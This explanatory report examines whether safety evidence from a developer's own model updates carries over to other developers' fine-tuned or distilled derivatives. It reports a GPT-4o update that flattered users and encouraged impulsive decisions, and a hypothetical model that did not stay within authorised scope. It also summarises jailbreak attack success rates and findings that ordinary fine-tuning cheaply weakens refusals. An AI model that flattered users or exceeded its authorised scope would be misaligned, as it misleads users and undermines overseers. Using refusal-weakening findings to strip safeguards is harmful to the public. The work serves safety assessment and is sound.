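# Does Safety Evidence from a Developer's Own Model Updates Carry Over to Another Developer's Derivative?

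## What is an update, what is a derivative, and what is a safety claim?

Companies that develop large AI models release new versions every few months. A company often argues that a new version is safe because it tested an older one thoroughly, the new one differs only a little, and the tests it repeated gave about the same results. Other companies, universities and hobbyists build their own models from the same originals, and they would like to use the same argument. Whether it works for them depends on what the original developer passes on, which in turn depends on how people make and change models.

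### How developers make a model and change it

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, a developer trains the network on an enormous quantity of text, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad language ability and knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model into something people can use, with examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes mostly from post-training.

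Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training the model further on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Adapter methods, of which LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the best known, freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, which costs far less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count LoRA among the tools available to a skilled developer with a single computing node.

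Merging combines the weights of two related models in chosen proportions. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace model families, used 50/50 and 25/75 mixes. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, so the model needs less memory. OpenAI stored over 90% of the weights in its gpt-oss models at 4.25 bits each, which let the larger model, with about 117 billion weights, fit on one 80-gigabyte chip (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

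In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so distillation works even when those weights are secret. It can also take little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

A distilled student can come to behave more like its teacher without inheriting any of the teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scored small networks for shared ancestry, with values near 1 where one network had inherited another's weights. Quantised copies and LoRA versions scored at least 0.996, and fine-tuned or pruned copies scored at least 0.855. Distilled students scored about 0.002, although distillation had raised their agreement with the teacher by 1.4 percentage points.

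People disagree about what counts as a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also include models distilled from another model's outputs. The wider definition is better suited to safety questions, because a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its behaviour, good or bad. Here, a derivative is a model that one developer makes from another developer's model, by changing its weights or by training on its outputs. An update is a changed version of a model made by the developer of the earlier version.

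### One original and two derivatives

This report uses an invented example throughout. Developer A trains a general-purpose model, A1, and publishes its weights for anyone to download, which makes A1 an open-weight model. A also runs A1 on its own servers for customers. Some months later, A trains A1 further on better data and releases the result as A2.

Developer B downloads A1 and fine-tunes it on medical textbooks and clinical conversations to make an assistant for doctors. Developer C trains its own base model from scratch, collects a large number of A2's answers, and trains the base model to answer in the same way. A is the original developer in both cases, but only B's model started from A's weights.

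A and B may use the same technique. The difference between A2 and B's assistant is who did the work, and therefore who holds the training data, the old test results and the notes on what went wrong last time.

A real model can descend from more than one developer's work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math line and trained them on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. The resulting models are derivatives of Alibaba's models because they inherit their weights, and students of R1 because they were distilled from it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared the weights of the 7-billion-parameter version with those of its Qwen base. A coarse measure of shared ancestry stayed above 0.999, while a finer measure of alignment between the two sets of weights fell. Other groups then trained DeepSeek's models further. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution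 via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve of these later models, including Zyphra's ZR1-1.5B and Skywork-OR1-7B, and still found R1's signature in the answers of all twelve. A user of ZR1-1.5B who wanted to rely on earlier safety tests would have to decide whether to look to Alibaba, DeepSeek or both.

That user at least knows the lineage, the documented chain of models, data and training steps behind a model, but many users do not. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and cites a measurement that over 60% of the models there have no documented parentage. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site. Nearly all had a model card, the standard description sheet, but the cards rarely disclosed distillation or training on another model's synthetic data in any standard form.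 They call this a "hidden heritage problem", meaning that a later developer cannot tell whether a model's refusals come from its maker or from some model further up the chain. If nobody knows which model was the A1, nobody can use A's tests to argue that the derivative is safe.

### Three kinds of safety claim

The claim "A1 is safe" is too vague to carry over. It usually stands for one of several narrower claims, each with a different basis. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to building structured safety arguments for AI, illustrates the difference with a robber who may fail to steal a diamond because he is an infant, because he is not inclined to steal, or because he is in jail.

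A capability claim is a claim that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, even when testers try hard to get it to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the strongest form, in which the model cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Few developers have evidence for anything so broad. OpenAI went some of the way with gpt-oss-120b. It tested the model as released, then trained its own versions for biological and cyber misuse, and concluded that even those stayed below its "High" capability threshold. Tests on the released model alone would support a claim only about that model. Since B is about to add medical knowledge to A1, B needs to know whether A tested only the released model or also versions trained for misuse.

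A propensity claim is a claim that a model could do something harmful but tends not to, such as deceiving its users or working around instructions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes such arguments as holding under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case. A's safety case might specify a chat window for the general public, whereas B deploys the model in a clinic after training it with rewards for sounding confident to doctors.

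The jail corresponds to a safeguard claim, which holds that trained refusals, filters or monitoring stop people from misusing abilities the model does have. Safeguards are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. If A1 complies with 8 requests out of 200, its rate is 4%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example of such an argument, whose premises include that nobody will modify the system to unlock its harmful abilities and that nobody will steal the weights. Once A publishes A1's weights, the argument can't rely on these premises, because anyone can get the weights without stealing them and modify the model.

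The same paper also offers refusal training as support for the claim that a system cannot do harm however people modify it. That seems too generous, because a refusal is a learned behaviour, and further training can change it without removing the underlying ability. Trained refusals therefore belong with the safeguards, even though they are part of the model's weights.

The balance among the three is likely to shift. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety arguments will rest mainly on inability and later ones less so, because models keep getting more capable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* goes further and predicts that sufficiently advanced systems will need arguments based on how the model behaves. That would make safety evidence less likely to carry over to derivatives, because most fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behavior.

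### What travels with the weights and what stays on the server

A model is one part of what a customer uses. Bengio and colleagues separate the model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, tools and content filters. Some safeguards are "baked into the model parameters", and others monitor and screen the model from outside while it runs.

Much of a product's safety can depend on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes a single model in two configurations. Fable, the general-use configuration, has additional safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. The service passed risky requests about cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, according to Axios'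 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, people who downloaded them would have had the model's abilities without the rerouting.

According to Tse and colleagues, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people run the model. They write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. Their own chapter on mitigation suggests that removing hazardous material from the pre-training data would also still help, since a later user can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. OpenAI made a similar point when it called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card, because other people would build the systems. It warned that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections of its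 own products.

For the invented case, the division comes out like this:

| Protection | Where it sits | B's medical assistant | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge from filtered pre-training data | A's weights | Has them, until B's own data fills them | Lacks them; C's own pre-training data decides |
| Trained refusals and other trained behaviour | A's weights | Starts with them; B's training may alter them | Has them only as far as A2's answers show them and C's training copies them |
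| Filters on requests and answers | A's servers | Lacks them | Lacks them, though they may have screened the answers C collected |
| Account checks | A's servers | Lacks them | Lacks them; A can check C as a customer but not C's users |
| Monitoring, and the power to shut off access | A's servers | Lacks them | Lacks them |
| Fixes that A makes in A2 | A2's weights | Lacks them unless B starts again from A2 | Has them only as far as A2's answers show them |

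B and C can build their own filters and monitoring, and a careful developer would. A safeguard claim about the resulting system would then rest on B's or C's filters, which A has never tested.

### The question

A has shown that moving from A1 to A2 did no harm. What does that establish about the models of B and C?

It helps to write the claim down. Let *h*(M) be some measure of harm for model M, for instance its attack success rate, and let *δ* be the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the comparison agrees in advance to tolerate. A has shown that

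*h*(A2) − *h*(A1) ≤ *δ*.

If A1 complies with 4% of harmful requests, A2 complies with 5%, and A had set the margin at two percentage points, then A passes. B needs to show that *h*(B) − *h*(A1) ≤ *δ*, where A1 is its reference model, the already assessed model to which it compares its own. C needs to show that *h*(C) − *h*(A2) ≤ *δ*, with A2 as its reference model. In the terms used in medicines regulation, A has shown comparability (a maker's changed product is not materially worse), whereas B and C would have to show similarity (one maker's product is close enough to another's to rely on the evidence for it).

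Neither B's inequality nor C's follows from A's. B's assistant and A2 both derive from A1, so A's comparison concerns a sibling of B's assistant. C's model descends from A2, but only through A2's answers.

Inferring B's result from A's requires assuming that B's change is the same kind as A's and that changes of that kind do little damage. That assumption might be true. Perhaps A1's refusals are sturdy and survive most ordinary training, in which case A's smooth update is some evidence of sturdiness, and B may benefit from it. Or perhaps A1's refusals are fragile, and the update went smoothly because A mixed safety examples into the new data, tested a dozen candidate versions and kept only one. B did not inherit that process. Both explanations predict the same 4% and 5%, so B cannot tell from the figures alone which is right.

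People often answer an easier question in place of this one, which is whether A1's own test results describe B's model. That question is about the level of a result rather than the effect of a change. If A measured 4% for A1, B can find out whether its own assistant is also near 4% by running the same test on it, even if A2 doesn't exist. B should first check what A tested. If A tested the hosted service with the filters on, the 4% describes a system that B never received, and A1's weights alone may do much worse even before B changes anything.

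## What does a developer's record with its own updates prove?

B can't show that its change is harmless just by pointing to A's many updates without known harm. That record may reflect A's careful work rather than a sturdy model, or A's tests may be too weak to detect damage. B therefore needs to know how developers decide that a new version is fit to release.

### When a new version gets new tests

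Developers don't repeat every test for every release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for Risk Reports that cover all of its public models together, every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and it may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

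For public releases, this trigger depends only on capability. An update that made a model more willing to deceive people without changing its abilities would not set off the trigger. The update would still get a system card, which Anthropic publishes with each new model.

Other companies have used similar triggers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applied to every new frontier model, but to an incremental update or a distilled model only if its capabilities had risen unexpectedly. It also applied when a change in deployment, such as publishing the weights, meant earlier reports no longer fitted. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, used fixed intervals, with the aim of running new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In addition to these company rules, EU law imposes its own duties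 to keep a model's safety report up to date.

Claude Fable 5.1 is a useful case, because its number suggests a small update to Fable 5. Anthropic did not treat it as one. In the system card, Anthropic calls it "a new large language model" and reports tests in seven areas. It ran most of them on Mythos 5.1, the configuration with fewer safeguards. It also relied on earlier work in several places:

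| Earlier result | What Anthropic did for the new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It had treated earlier models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Treated the new model the same way | The new model is more capable overall, so this is the cautious assumption |
| It had judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Reached the same conclusion after new tests, some by human experts | Gains were modest and the disqualifying weaknesses remained |
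| It had run automated tests of AI research skill on earlier models | Did not run them | Recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them |
| It had tested an earlier snapshot of the new model, trained without refusals | Used the results for the final model | The final model's refusals would have hidden its abilities, and Anthropic considered the snapshot representative |

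In the first row, Anthropic assumes that a danger carries over, which is cautious. If Mythos 5 could help someone make a weapon, a more capable successor probably can too. If that assumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary safeguards. In the second row, Anthropic carries over reassurance, but it also collected new evidence. Biology experts who had worked with both models rated the new one equal to Mythos 5 or lower.

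Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. Its example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Retesting showed that the new model had less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. Anyone who had assumed that version 5.1 would behave like version 5 would have missed both declines.

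Some of the evidence came from inside Anthropic. METR, an outside evaluator, tested the model for ten business days and could read its reasoning. METR also had the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. B gets no such inside evidence when it downloads A1's weights.

Anthropic made a much simpler argument for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it announced them, it reported an alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and said that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the two were the same underlying model. Reusing an assessment is about as safe as it can be in that case. However, Fable 5 passed some risky requests to a weaker model, and the Mythos 5 assessment does not cover the model that answered them.

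### Tests for accepting an update

An update can be better on average but worse for some users. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time, but its errors are on elderly patients, and nobody tells her.

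They then looked for the same effect in real data by training one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. When both used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict deaths in hospital, the second was clearly better overall but got only 40% of the first one's correct cases right. Few commercial updates involve such a large increase in data, so 40% is an extreme figure, but it shows how many new errors a better overall score can hide.

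The usual remedy is to test separate slices, such as languages, topics or groups of users, and to set a non-inferiority margin for each. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show that the wording of the release rule then matters a great deal. Let *d* be the measured worsening on a slice, *σ* its standard error (a measure of how noisy the test is) and *δ* the margin. A developer might release the update if it finds no significant harm:

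*d* − 1.645*σ* ≤ *δ*.

Or it might release the update only if it can show that any harm is within the margin:

*d* + 1.645*σ* ≤ *δ*.

The two rules differ only in a sign. Suppose an update truly lowers a quality score by 0.20, four times the margin of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The developer releases it about 56% of the time under the first rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the second. A small, noisy test has a large *σ*, which makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder.

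The "no detected harm" rule gets worse with more slices, because a developer who makes many comparisons usually demands stronger evidence before calling any one of them harmful. In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice, one slice had a drop of 0.022, slightly beyond its margin of 0.020. The rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, while an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. No test could have reliably detected so small a harm. That is a reason to hold the update back, but under the "no detected harm" rule, failing to detect harm leads to release.

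A developer that follows the full procedure chooses one candidate, freezes it, and then compares it with the current version on fresh examples. If the candidate fails on any slice, the current version stays in service. The probability of releasing an update that is worse than the current version by more than the margin on any named slice is then at most 5%, or whatever limit the developer chose. This assumes that the fresh examples are independent draws from the population the developer cares about. The guarantee doesn't cover unnamed slices or later changes in how people use the model.

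Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in their tests on images of handwritten digits, the procedure kept the old model every time because there was too little data to approve a new one. They have not shown that it works for large language models.

B could use this procedure, but A's passing result would be of limited use to B. A would have chosen slices for its own customers, and these may not include questions about drug doses. A can also keep A1 in service if A2 fails, but B has no equally good fallback, because A1 without B's training is not yet the product B wants to sell.

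#### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers often train several candidates and keep the one that scores best. The winner's score is then partly luck, and retesting the winner on the same data repeats that luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated searches through 100 harmful candidates, and 97.5% of the searches ended in a harmful release when the test didn't account for the number of candidates. Correcting for that number reduced the rate to 3.0%.

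Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, deals with the same problem where a developer has no fresh data to spare. The procedure works as follows:

- Divide the available data into three parts.
- Choose the best candidate on two parts and judge it on the third, then rotate until each part has served as judge.
- Resample the pooled results thousands of times to see how far the measured gain could vary by chance.
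- Accept the update only if the low end of that range is above a minimum gain. Otherwise keep the current model.

Sunaryono scored every accepted update on data set aside from the start. An accepted update that brought no gain there counted as a false improvement, even if it did no harm. On 11 new datasets, a rule that accepted any measured gain produced 19.1% false improvements, against 1.1% for BRIDGE. On 12 clinical tasks, the figures were 20.0% and zero. Small gains were the least reliable. Between 38% and 64% of the updates that the simple rule accepted for a measured gain of half a percentage point or less were false improvements.

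The models were conventional classifiers, such as decision trees, not language models. The formal limit on false improvements also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. Sunaryono claims the limit without qualification only for the synthetic tasks, where it was 3.56%. The limit covers how often the acceptance procedure errs across many tasks, so a developer who doesn't use that procedure can't claim it.

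#### Looking only where two models disagree

If an old and a new model give the same answer to a question, the new one can't have made that answer worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases an acceptance test called DISCERN on this fact. Suppose both models sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "not urgent", and they disagree on 1% of messages. The error rate can't have risen by more than one percentage point, whatever the right answers are. If the test allows a rise of up to two points, the update passes without anyone checking messages by hand.

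When the models disagree more often, people label only a sample of the disagreements. The developer can check the results as often as it likes and stop as soon as they are clear. In trials on 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Where labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling messages at random.

Of the three methods, this one suits B best, since B holds A1's weights and can run both models on its own patients' messages. B would be using A's method of comparison, not A's result. But the method has fairly severe limits. The basic version assumes that messages keep arriving from the same population, and the language models in the trials (up to 1.4 billion weights) did classification tasks. Balachandran makes no claim about open-ended answers that a judge has to grade. A chatbot almost never words an answer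 exactly the same way twice, so nearly every answer would count as a disagreement.

### An update that went wrong

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's account, the usual tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later blamed a combination of changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

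In the terms used above, flattery was a slice that nobody had named. The new reward also made this update different in kind from earlier ones, so the earlier record was a poor guide even for OpenAI, which had all of its own files.

A developer can also catch a bad update before release. Suppose A trains a third version, A3, and finds in internal tests that it does not reliably stay within the scope its users authorise. A then shelves it.

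An outsider counting A's harmful updates would miss A3, because A never released it. Unless A reported the failure, the outsider might not know A3 existed.

### Twelve harmless updates

Suppose A has released twelve updates and none has done any harm. Let *p* be the chance that an update does harm, and assume that it is the same each time and that the updates are independent. The chance of twelve harmless updates in a row is (1 − *p*)^12. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

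*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

From its perfect record, A can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of its updates do harm. Five harmless updates would give a limit of about 45%, and A would need 59 to lower it to 5%.

Even the 22% may be too generous, for two reasons. First, if A counts an update as harmless whenever its tests find no significant harm, the record may include updates that a non-inferiority test would have rejected. Second, small losses can add up. If A compares each version only with the one before and accepts a worsening of two percentage points each time, twelve passing updates could raise the attack success rate from 4% to 28%. Sunaryono calls this kind of slow decline through repeated approvals bio-creep. A can avoid it by also comparing each new version with A1.

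The calculation also assumes that the next change comes from the same process as the first twelve. Statisticians call the underlying idea exchangeability. Changes are exchangeable if, before seeing the results, nobody would have a reason to put them in one order rather than another. If the same team at A makes its thirteenth update with the same kind of data and checks, that update is roughly exchangeable with the first twelve, and the 22% applies to it. The 22% may not apply if the team introduces a new kind of reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

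B's assistant fails this test because anyone shown the thirteen changes without their results could pick out B's. B has different staff, trains on clinical conversations, rewards the model for sounding confident to doctors and has never seen A's checks. Its assistant may turn out to be safe, but the 22% is not an estimate of its risk, because that figure comes from A's twelve updates and B's change is of a different kind.

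### What the release gate does to the record

A's record includes only the twelve updates that A chose to release. It doesn't show how many versions A trained and rejected, so it's hard to tell whether the record reflects a sturdy model or a careful developer.

Two imaginary versions of A could release harmful updates at about the same rate for different reasons. In the first, A1 is sturdy, so only 5% of changes to it do harm, and A releases every change without testing. In the second, A1 is fragile and half of all changes do harm, but A's release tests catch 95% of the harmful ones and let all the harmless ones through. Out of 1,000 changes to the fragile model, A would release 500 harmless ones and 25 harmful ones, so 25 of the 525 released updates, or just under 5%, would be harmful.

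| | Sturdy model, no release tests | Fragile model, good release tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that do harm | 5% | 50% |
| Released updates that do harm | 5% | 4.8% |
| Chance of twelve harmless releases in a row | 54% | 56% |
| Chance that an untested change by B does harm, if B's changes are like A's | 5% | 50% |

The two public records are almost identical, but B's risk differs by a factor of ten. The last row also includes an assumption that favors B, which is that B makes the same kinds of change as A.

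Better release tests make A's public record less informative about A1. A developer with perfect tests would have a perfect record however fragile its model was. So B should ask A for the results of every version it trained, including the rejected ones. If A rejected two of 14 versions, A1 is probably fairly sturdy under the changes that A makes, but if A rejected 28 of 40, B has reason to worry.

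B can build its own release tests, and if they are good, its product may be as safe as A's. B's safety claim would then rightly rest on those tests.

### What B can still learn from A

A's experience is of some use to B, because the two models start from the same weights and some facts about how those weights respond to change should hold no matter who changes them.

The case for carrying A's evidence over to B's derivative is strongest when B repeats a change A has already tested. Suppose A quantised A1 to four bits and found that the attack success rate stayed at 4%. If B applies the same method to the same weights, it is close to rerunning A's experiment, and a very different result would be surprising. A's finding is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning on medical conversations, where the result depends on data A has never seen.

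Evidence of harm usually carries over more easily than evidence of safety. If A finds that a few hundred ordinary training examples are enough to weaken A1's refusals, B knows that the weights it has downloaded have this weakness. B would be reckless to assume that its own examples are less harmful. But if A finds no damage after a few hundred examples, B knows only that those examples did none. Anthropic reasoned the same way about known weapons when it cautiously assumed, without waiting for proof, that a danger from earlier models carried over.

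A's record is also stronger evidence if its updates varied. Twelve updates that include a new language, a new training reward, a smaller format and a batch of legal documents test the model in more ways than twelve that all add recent news articles, which repeat one experiment. If A also reports the versions it rejected, an unbroken run of safe results across such different changes is evidence that A1 tends to stay safe when modified, which also supports B's case.

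#### Adjusting for known differences

Sometimes it is possible to go further and recalculate A's results for B's circumstances. A finding is transportable if people know enough about the differences between two settings to correct for them. Say that A keeps records of 60 training runs, released and unreleased:

- A mixed safety examples into the data for 50 runs, and one of these did harm (2%).
- A left them out of 10 runs, and four of these did harm (40%).

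A's overall figure is 5 out of 60, or about 8%. If B plans to train without safety examples, the relevant figure is 40%. If B adds them, it is 2%. In general, the estimate for B is the harm rate for each kind of change, weighted by how often B makes that kind of change:

*P*(harm for B) = Σ *P*(harm | kind of change) × *P*(kind of change for B).

The formula works only if A has tried every kind of change that B intends to make. If A never trained without safety examples, its records have no data for that line, and reweighting can't supply it. The kinds must also separate runs by the features that affect safety. If the ten runs without safety examples also had the most training steps, the extra steps may have caused the damage, in which case adding safety examples would not protect B. With only ten runs in that group, 40% is at best a rough estimate.

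B would need the number of training steps, the type of data, the rewards and the results for each run. A rarely publishes this much detail about its updates, and may regard all of it as a trade secret.

#### Arguments by analogy

Without such records, B can only argue by analogy that its assistant is safe because it is like A1, which is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists analogy, alongside deduction and statistics, among the forms of reasoning that can connect evidence to a claim. It also calls for well-defined comparators or baselines, and notes that developers often compare an AI system with a person or an older system that nobody ever formally certified. Showing that a system is no worse than its baseline gives little assurance if nobody checked how safe the baseline was.

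B would therefore have to say exactly which A1 it means, including the version, the settings and whether A's filters were on, and show that A's evidence for that configuration is sound. It would then have to show that its assistant resembles A1 in whatever makes A1 safe. Similar weights are not enough to show this. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model to imitate R1, the model's weights barely changed on a coarse measure.

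B also has to address the differences it already knows about. It added medical knowledge, so it has to recheck any claim that A1 lacks some dangerous biological skill. It rewarded confident answers, so it has to recheck any claim about honesty. A sentence of explanation is enough for a difference such as a new name or screen colour scheme. Anthropic accepts a similar burden for its own models when it promises to justify any grouping of similar models, and it can look up what it did to each one.

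C is in a weaker position than B. Its model does not contain A's weights, so A's knowledge of how those weights respond to quantisation or further training doesn't directly apply to it. C can argue that its model's answers resemble A2's, but it has to show this by testing its own model, and A's twelve harmless updates don't reduce the testing needed.

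## What happens to a model's safety when another developer fine-tunes it?

Training a model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. B's training data are medical textbooks and clinical conversations, and nothing in them teaches the assistant to help with harmful requests, but training on them could still weaken A1's refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Another group found the same after training a Llama 2 model on school mathematics. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues review this work and suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know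 they are deploying a less safe model. People who want to remove a model's refusals can do so cheaply and keep most of its other abilities.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Part of the explanation may be that refusals are stock phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of the answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with the same few words.

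They then trained one copy of a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and another copy to answer them with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. Both copies learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. The model seems to learn a fixed refusal as it would any arbitrary phrase, with little connection to what makes the request harmful. A fixed refusal is also far from what the model would otherwise write. It produced a training signal (the size of the attempted correction) of 58.6, compared with 7.3 for a refusal that explained the problem with the particular request.

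If that account is right, tailored refusals should last longer than stock ones, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues taught refusals to models that had none, trained them further on harmless data and measured how often they gave harmful answers. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 10.5% to 70.1% with tailored refusals and from 23.9% to 86.5% with "hard" refusals. The tailored rate ended lower mainly because it started lower, as the rises were 60 and 63 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose slightly more with tailored refusals than with hard ones (30 points against 26). The rise was clearly smaller with tailored refusals only in a third comparison (26 points against 38).

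*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. Safety training may affect only the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. Pre-training used far more data than safety training, so further training may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. A safe model may also sit in a "safe basin", a region of similar weight settings that are all safe, and fine-tuning may move it out. These explanations can all be true at once, but they would lead B to different precautions. B should change the weights as little as possible if the problem is leaving the basin, but keeping the change small may not preserve safety if the problem is the content of the data.

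Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the original answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had written, then fine-tuned that model on them. It became far less harmful than it had after training on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it was at first slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the loss of safety must have come from the content or format of the original answers, which was new to the model. They also cite work that found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats to be the most damaging kinds of harmless data.

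This is awkward for B, because new content is the reason for fine-tuning A1 at all. Medical textbooks also contain plenty of lists.

### How much safety do derivatives lose?

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on four harmless tasks, with 9,000 examples for each. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a film review was favourable, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Across three sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91%.

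The rise varied widely between models. It was 13.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3.5 for Llama-3-8B and 0.5 for GLM-4-9B. It also varied by task, with Qwen3-1.7B becoming 24.7 points worse after training on film reviews and 6.5 points worse after training on pairs of sentences. In three of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model became slightly safer. Five of the 20 would have been within a two-point margin, the one used in the example of A.

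Wang and colleagues made their own derivatives, but in *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten that other people had published, which is closer to B's situation. They sent each derivative and its base model 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests phrased to get past a model's refusals.

| Purpose of the derivative | Base model | Base's attack success rate | Derivative's rate | Change in points |
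|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian language | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.5% | 32.1% | −8.4 |
| Financial reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 72.2% | +2.8 |
| Japanese language | gemma-2b-it | 22.0% | 26.3% | +4.3 |
| Korean language | gemma-7b-it | 34.0% | 38.6% | +4.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 70.7% | +5.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B | 50.9% | 61.1% | +10.2 |
| Medical consultation | Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 64.7% | +10.5 |
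| Clinical medicine | Phi-4 | 25.2% | 39.9% | +14.7 |
| Role play | Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1% | 74.7% | +16.6 |
| Chinese reasoning and science | Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 58.0% | +32.3 |
| Average | | 44.5% | 53.8% | +9.3 |

Nine of the ten became less safe, including both medical models. B can't simply add 9.3 points to A1's rate, however, because the standard deviation of the ten changes is 10.7 points, which is larger than their average. Suppose B's assistant were an eleventh model from the same population, and suppose that the changes in that population follow a bell curve. The range that would contain B's change 95% of the time is then

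9.3 ± 2.26 × 10.7 × √(1 + 1/10),

or from about −16 to +35 points. Even under these generous assumptions, B would not know whether its assistant had become safer or much worse.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found smaller losses. They scored public derivatives of four base models on harmful requests, from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The average score fell by 4.9 points for derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and by 2.3 for derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B. It rose by 0.7 for derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B and by 1.4 for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B. The 4.9-point loss is somewhat too high because it includes the raw Llama model from before its instruction and safety training, which is not a derivative. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

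Several things could explain the difference from *NeST*. Han and Takahashi chose their models by hand for variety, including some built to screen harmful content and others deliberately made less safe. They also gave every model the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and B's users might not do this. They say that the sample is not random and that the averages are not estimates for public derivatives in general.

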